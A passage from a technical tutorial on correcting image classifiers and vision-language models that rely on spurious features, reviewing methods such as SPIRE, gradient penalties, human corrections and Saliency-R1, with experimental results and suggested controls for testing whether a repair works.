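A network may compute the right feature but give it too little weight. Suppose the layer before the logits has one unit for hulls and one for water, and their weights in the ship logit are 1 and 3. Researchers can freeze everything up to those units and fit only the two weights on data where water doesn't predict the label. The water weight should fall towards zero. This takes much less compute than retraining the whole network, but it can't help if no combination of the existing units represents hulls.

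In controlled experiments, Plumb and colleagues found that SPIRE worked better when they retrained only the last layer. They then used SPIRE this way on a network trained on all of COCO. Out of about 2,700 pairs of objects, they had found 29 in which hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision on the original data | 64.1% | 63.7% |
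| Average precision on balanced data, for the 29 pairs | 46.2% | 47.3% |
| Average precision on UnRel | 38.9% | 41.3% |
| Average precision on SpatialSense | 20.3% | 20.7% |

UnRel and SpatialSense are separate collections that show objects in unusual contexts. The gains are small, but they are useful evidence because the network was not trained on either collection. The repair was far from complete, as the average difference in detection between photographs with and without the spurious object shrank by 14.2%, and the corresponding difference in false detections by 28.1%.

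A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better network. If detection of rackets fell from 86.6% to 60% in photographs with people and stayed at 41.2% in the others, the gap would shrink by more than half even though the network had improved on neither group. Worst-group accuracy, the measure used in the Waterbirds experiment, avoids this problem because it is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

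SPIRE normally needs the outlines of objects to make its edits. For the tennis rackets, Plumb and colleagues also tried a version that needs only labels for whether a person is present. It trains a linear classifier to recognise people from the network's internal representation, then adds or removes a person by moving the representation across the classifier's boundary. This reduced the gap in false detections by 44.9%, compared with 27.3% for editing the images, but it reduced the gap in detection by only 9.1%, compared with 31.3%. Editing the representation is a reasonable substitute when the main problem is false detections.

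### Labels for several objects

Training with one label per image can teach a network to score secondary objects low. In the earlier example of a dog with a ball, "ball" had a logit of 6 and a softmax probability of 0.117. If the label is "dog", the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the ball's logit equals that probability:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_{\text{ball}}}=P_{\text{ball}}=0.117$$

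The gradient is positive, so training lowers the ball's logit even though the ball is in the picture.

Multi-label training replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, so "dog" and "ball" can both have a probability near 1. The gradient for the ball's logit is then $\sigma(S_{\text{ball}})-y_{\text{ball}}$, where $y_{\text{ball}}$ is 1 if the labels include the ball and 0 otherwise. At a logit of 6, the gradient is about $-0.002$ with the label and 0.998 without it. A missing label therefore pushes the ball's logit down more than eight times as hard as single-label training does. Before switching, researchers should complete the labels or leave unchecked classes out of the loss.

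Giving each class a separate output helps when a network recognises the ball but scores another class higher, but not when it infers the ball from the lawn. The COCO network in the SPIRE study had separate outputs and still relied on context for 29 pairs of objects. In one of these pairs, it had learned to treat a cat as evidence against a tie. This resembles the case in which a dog lowers the ball's logit, and the remedy is to add photographs that contain both objects.

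If the network doesn't respond to balls at all, it needs more examples of balls in different places. Pasting balls into photographs is an easy way to make them, but the researchers should paste other objects too. Otherwise the network may learn to recognise the edges of a pasted object instead of the ball.

### Input dropout and ensembles

None of these repairs suits a network that classifies images from scattered pixels with no recognisable content, because there is no object to add, remove or label. Carter and colleagues tried two general remedies for overinterpretation. The first, input dropout, sets each pixel to zero with 20% probability during both training and testing. The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and the corrupted versions in CIFAR-10-C.

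| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with dropout | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 91.02% | 69.44% | 75.46% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.15% | 75.08% | 80.35% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 91.09% | 74.14% | 80.43% |

All three networks lost a little accuracy on clean images and gained five to six points on corrupted ones. Their sufficient subsets also became larger, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign of less overinterpretation. But dropout adds noise, so part of the gain may come from training on noisy images. The larger subsets are also partly to be expected, because if dropout removes a fifth of the visible pixels, a subset has to be a quarter larger to leave the same number visible.

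The second remedy is an ensemble, which averages the logits of several networks. Suppose two networks each choose between the same two classes, and each relies on a different subset of pixels. When its subset is visible, a network's logit for the correct class is 6 higher than its logit for the other class. Otherwise the two logits are equal. Each network then reaches a probability of 0.998 on its own subset. The ensemble's logit difference on that subset is 3, which gives 0.953, so it needs both subsets to reach 0.99. Carter and colleagues found larger subsets for ensembles than for their individual members. An ensemble of five ResNet18s also reached 96.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.00% on CIFAR-10-C.

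Averaging weakens tendencies that differ between networks. If all five networks have learned from images of ships at sea, they probably all rely on the water, and so will their average.

### Penalising gradients in irrelevant regions

Researchers who know which part of an image should not matter can include that knowledge in the training loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, mark the irrelevant pixels of image $n$ with a mask $A_n$, which is 1 where a pixel should have no effect and 0 elsewhere. The network then minimises

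$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term rewards correct answers, where $y_{nk}$ is the label and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The second penalises large gradients at the marked pixels, and the third keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small. Ross and colleagues don't reward large gradients at relevant pixels, because an important pixel may have a small gradient when the network is confident.

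The penalty uses log probabilities, which worked best in practice. With two classes, the penalised gradient is $1-2P$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. The gradient of the probability itself is $P(1-P)$ times that same gradient. At $P=0.99$ these factors are $-0.98$ and $0.0099$, so a penalty on the probability would hardly affect confident predictions.

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the patch's shade revealed the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test images. With the patches marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without patches. This is strong evidence that the network stopped relying on the patch, because the test changed the patches and didn't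 depend on a saliency map.

The penalty's strength is hard to choose. Validation images from the same source contain the same misleading patches, so choosing the strength by validation accuracy may lead to a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are of similar size. If $\lambda_1$ is much higher than that, the network stops learning the task.

The method also needs masks, though perhaps not many. In an experiment with tiny coloured images that either of two rules could classify, the network always learned the rule about the corners. Masking the corners in about 5% of the images made it switch to the other rule. When every training batch included some masked images, 50 of them (0.2% of the data) were enough.

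A small gradient doesn't guarantee that a feature has no effect. Let $s$ be 0 for a photograph without a source tag and 1 for one with it, and suppose the tag contributes

$$h(s)=3s^2-2s^3$$

to the horse logit. The slope is zero at both $s=0$ and $s=1$, so the penalty is zero for every training photograph. Yet adding the tag raises the logit by 1. A network can therefore satisfy the penalty and still depend on the tag.

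### Corrections from a person

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes an iterative method for this kind of correction. The model selects an image and presents its predicted label and an explanation. A person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the mistake. The model then trains on the correction, and the process repeats.

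The correction can be used as a mask for the gradient penalty or to make counterexamples. A counterexample is a copy of the image with the same label but with the irrelevant part changed, such as a horse photograph with a random pattern in place of the source tag. Counterexamples avoid the weakness of the gradient penalty because they change the feature completely, so the model would have to give the same answer with and without the tag.

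Schramowski and colleagues tested both forms of correction on pictures of clothing with misleading patches, using simulated users who never made mistakes. Without corrections, the network scored 48% on test images with random patches. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same score as with the gradient penalty. Real users would miss some faults, so these figures are probably a best case.

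They also returned to the PASCAL VOC horses. Saliency maps for a VGG16 network trained on five classes highlighted the source tag in horse photographs, but no longer did after the network was retrained with the penalty. However, the maps and the penalty both used input gradients, so the maps were almost certain to change. Test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%, and the network may have lost a useful shortcut or become worse in general. Adding the tag to a photograph of a car, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done with a Ferrari, would have been a more informative test.

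Their study of sugar beet leaves includes such a test. A network learned to detect a leaf disease in discs of tissue lying on agar, a jelly that supplies nutrients. It used hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, and reached 99% accuracy, but its saliency maps highlighted the agar when the leaves were diseased. A plant biologist judged the background irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty on its Grad-CAM maps.

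| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The scores are balanced accuracies, for which guessing would give 50%. The corrected network did better with both replacements, by 6 points with one and 32 with the other, so the correction changed more than the map. It lost accuracy when the background changed, either because it still used the agar or because the altered images were unfamiliar. The penalty was less successful on ordinary colour images, where the researchers couldn't find a setting that made the network ignore the background completely.

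### Random maps that worked as well

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) gives the strongest reason to doubt improvements from explanation-based training. The paper covers visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train the model to be more sensitive to the regions that people consider relevant. Both had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing. For example, a model that had learned only that bananas are usually yellow would do badly if most of the test bananas were green.

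Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the human maps inverted to favour irrelevant regions, and again with random values in their place. They either fixed the random values at the start or changed them in every pass through the data.

| Maps used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
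| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Fixed random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Changing random regions | 48.1% | 49.2% |

HINT seems to score 8.1 points higher than the ordinary model, but only 0.1 points higher than a model trained the same way with random maps. None of the differences between the kinds of map were statistically significant.

Shrestha and colleagues explain the gains as a side effect of making the model fit its training data less closely. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. It also lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on VQAv2, a related dataset where common answers stay the same between training and testing. The researchers then dropped the maps and added a penalty that pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With the penalty applied to only 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2.

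Models trained with relevant maps based more of their correct answers on relevant regions than models trained with other maps did, but this training didn't make their answers more accurate. The effect on sensitivity was also limited, since for 70% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region wasn't among the three most relevant ones.

This result doesn't refute the experiments with patches and leaves. In VQA-CPv2, the shortcut lies in the wording of the question, so anything that weakens the model's confidence in common answers may help. A grey patch is a specific part of the image, and random masks would rarely cover it. A control run with random masks would be an easy way to test this prediction.

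### Rewarding a vision-language model for its map

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its saliency map adds up how much each image patch contributes directly to the logits of the answer's words through the model's attention layers. It counts only information that reaches the answer through the written reasoning. The map needs no extra runs of the model, so it takes little enough compute to use during training.

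For each training question, the model writes eight responses, and each one receives the reward

$$R=R_{\text{accuracy}}+R_{\text{format}}+\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{box}}M_i}{\sum_iM_i}$$

The first term is 1 if the answer is correct, and the second is 1 if the response follows the required format; otherwise each is 0. The last is the share of the map $M$ that falls inside a box around the relevant region. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose two responses are correct and well formatted, with 20% and 40% of their maps inside the box. Their rewards are 2.2 and 2.4, so training favours the second. If all eight responses are correct and well formatted, their rewards differ only in the last term.

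Gong and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 8,080 such questions, after first training them on worked examples of reasoning. The table shows the effect on the larger version, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Original model | After the first stage | After Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalBench (finding the odd one out) | 49.1% | 57.1% | 63.7% |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 84.0% | 87.2% | 88.2% |
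| POPE (whether an object is present) | 86.7% | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| MMBench (general questions) | 82.8% | 78.8% | 81.8% |

These gains also include the effect of rewarding correct answers. A run without the saliency reward scored 1.5 points lower on average over nine benchmarks, which is the best estimate of what that reward added. The reward also raised the share of the saliency map inside the box from 25.3% to 30.1% on held-out questions, so about 70% still lay outside.

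No run used randomly placed boxes, so it isn't clear whether the 1.5 points depend on marking the right region. In another run, the saliency reward alone came within 0.6 points of the full method. A response could earn this reward only if it had the required format, so the run also trained the model to reason in that format. The result therefore may not mean that the boxes are very informative.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the trained model's answers depended more on the relevant region. They added noise either inside or outside the box, at two strengths, and measured accuracy. They report that the trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the noise was inside the box and less when it was outside. The published figures support only the first claim, because the trained model lost at least as much accuracy as the original in all four conditions. In one condition, both models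 lost 15.4 points. The training may have increased the model's dependence on the relevant region, but there is no sign that it reduced the dependence on the background.

Training on the saliency reward may also have made the map less reliable. Gong and colleagues tested the map's faithfulness with insertion and deletion on a Qwen model that hadn't yet been trained on that reward. The map leaves out indirect contributions, so training could increase its score by moving information about the background onto indirect paths. Repeating the deletion test on the trained model would help detect this.

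Twelve volunteers rated the trained model's maps 4.5 out of 5 and the original model's maps 3.6. These ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness, since the training rewarded maps for covering the region people had marked.

### Testing the repair

These experiments suggest three controls for any repair that uses saliency maps.

1. Repeat the training with random maps. Move each mask or box to a random place in its image, keep its size and shape, and leave every other setting unchanged. Only the gain over this run is evidence that the content of the maps matters.
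2. Test the model on data from another source, where the spurious feature is absent or no longer predicts the label. Report training accuracy and worst-group accuracy as well.
3. Repeat the intervention that revealed the fault, on fresh images and with the same control edits. If hiding the water lowered the ship logit by 3 before the repair and still lowers it by 2.8 afterwards, the repair has mostly failed, whatever the new map looks like.

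The third control works best with an edit that the model never saw in training. A network trained on images with grey boxes over the water may have learned to ignore the boxes but still rely on water, so its prediction could change when someone paints a quay over the water instead. New saliency maps are useful too, but they should come from a different method than the one used in the loss or reward.

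A successful repair can also expose another fault. When Ross and colleagues stopped their network from using the corners of the coloured images, it switched to the second rule, which worked just as well. They turned this into a search method that needs no human-made masks. The method trains a network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another network with that penalty, and repeats. On the digits with grey patches, the second network already recovered normal accuracy. Some later networks used the patches again, so someone still has to examine each network and choose among them.
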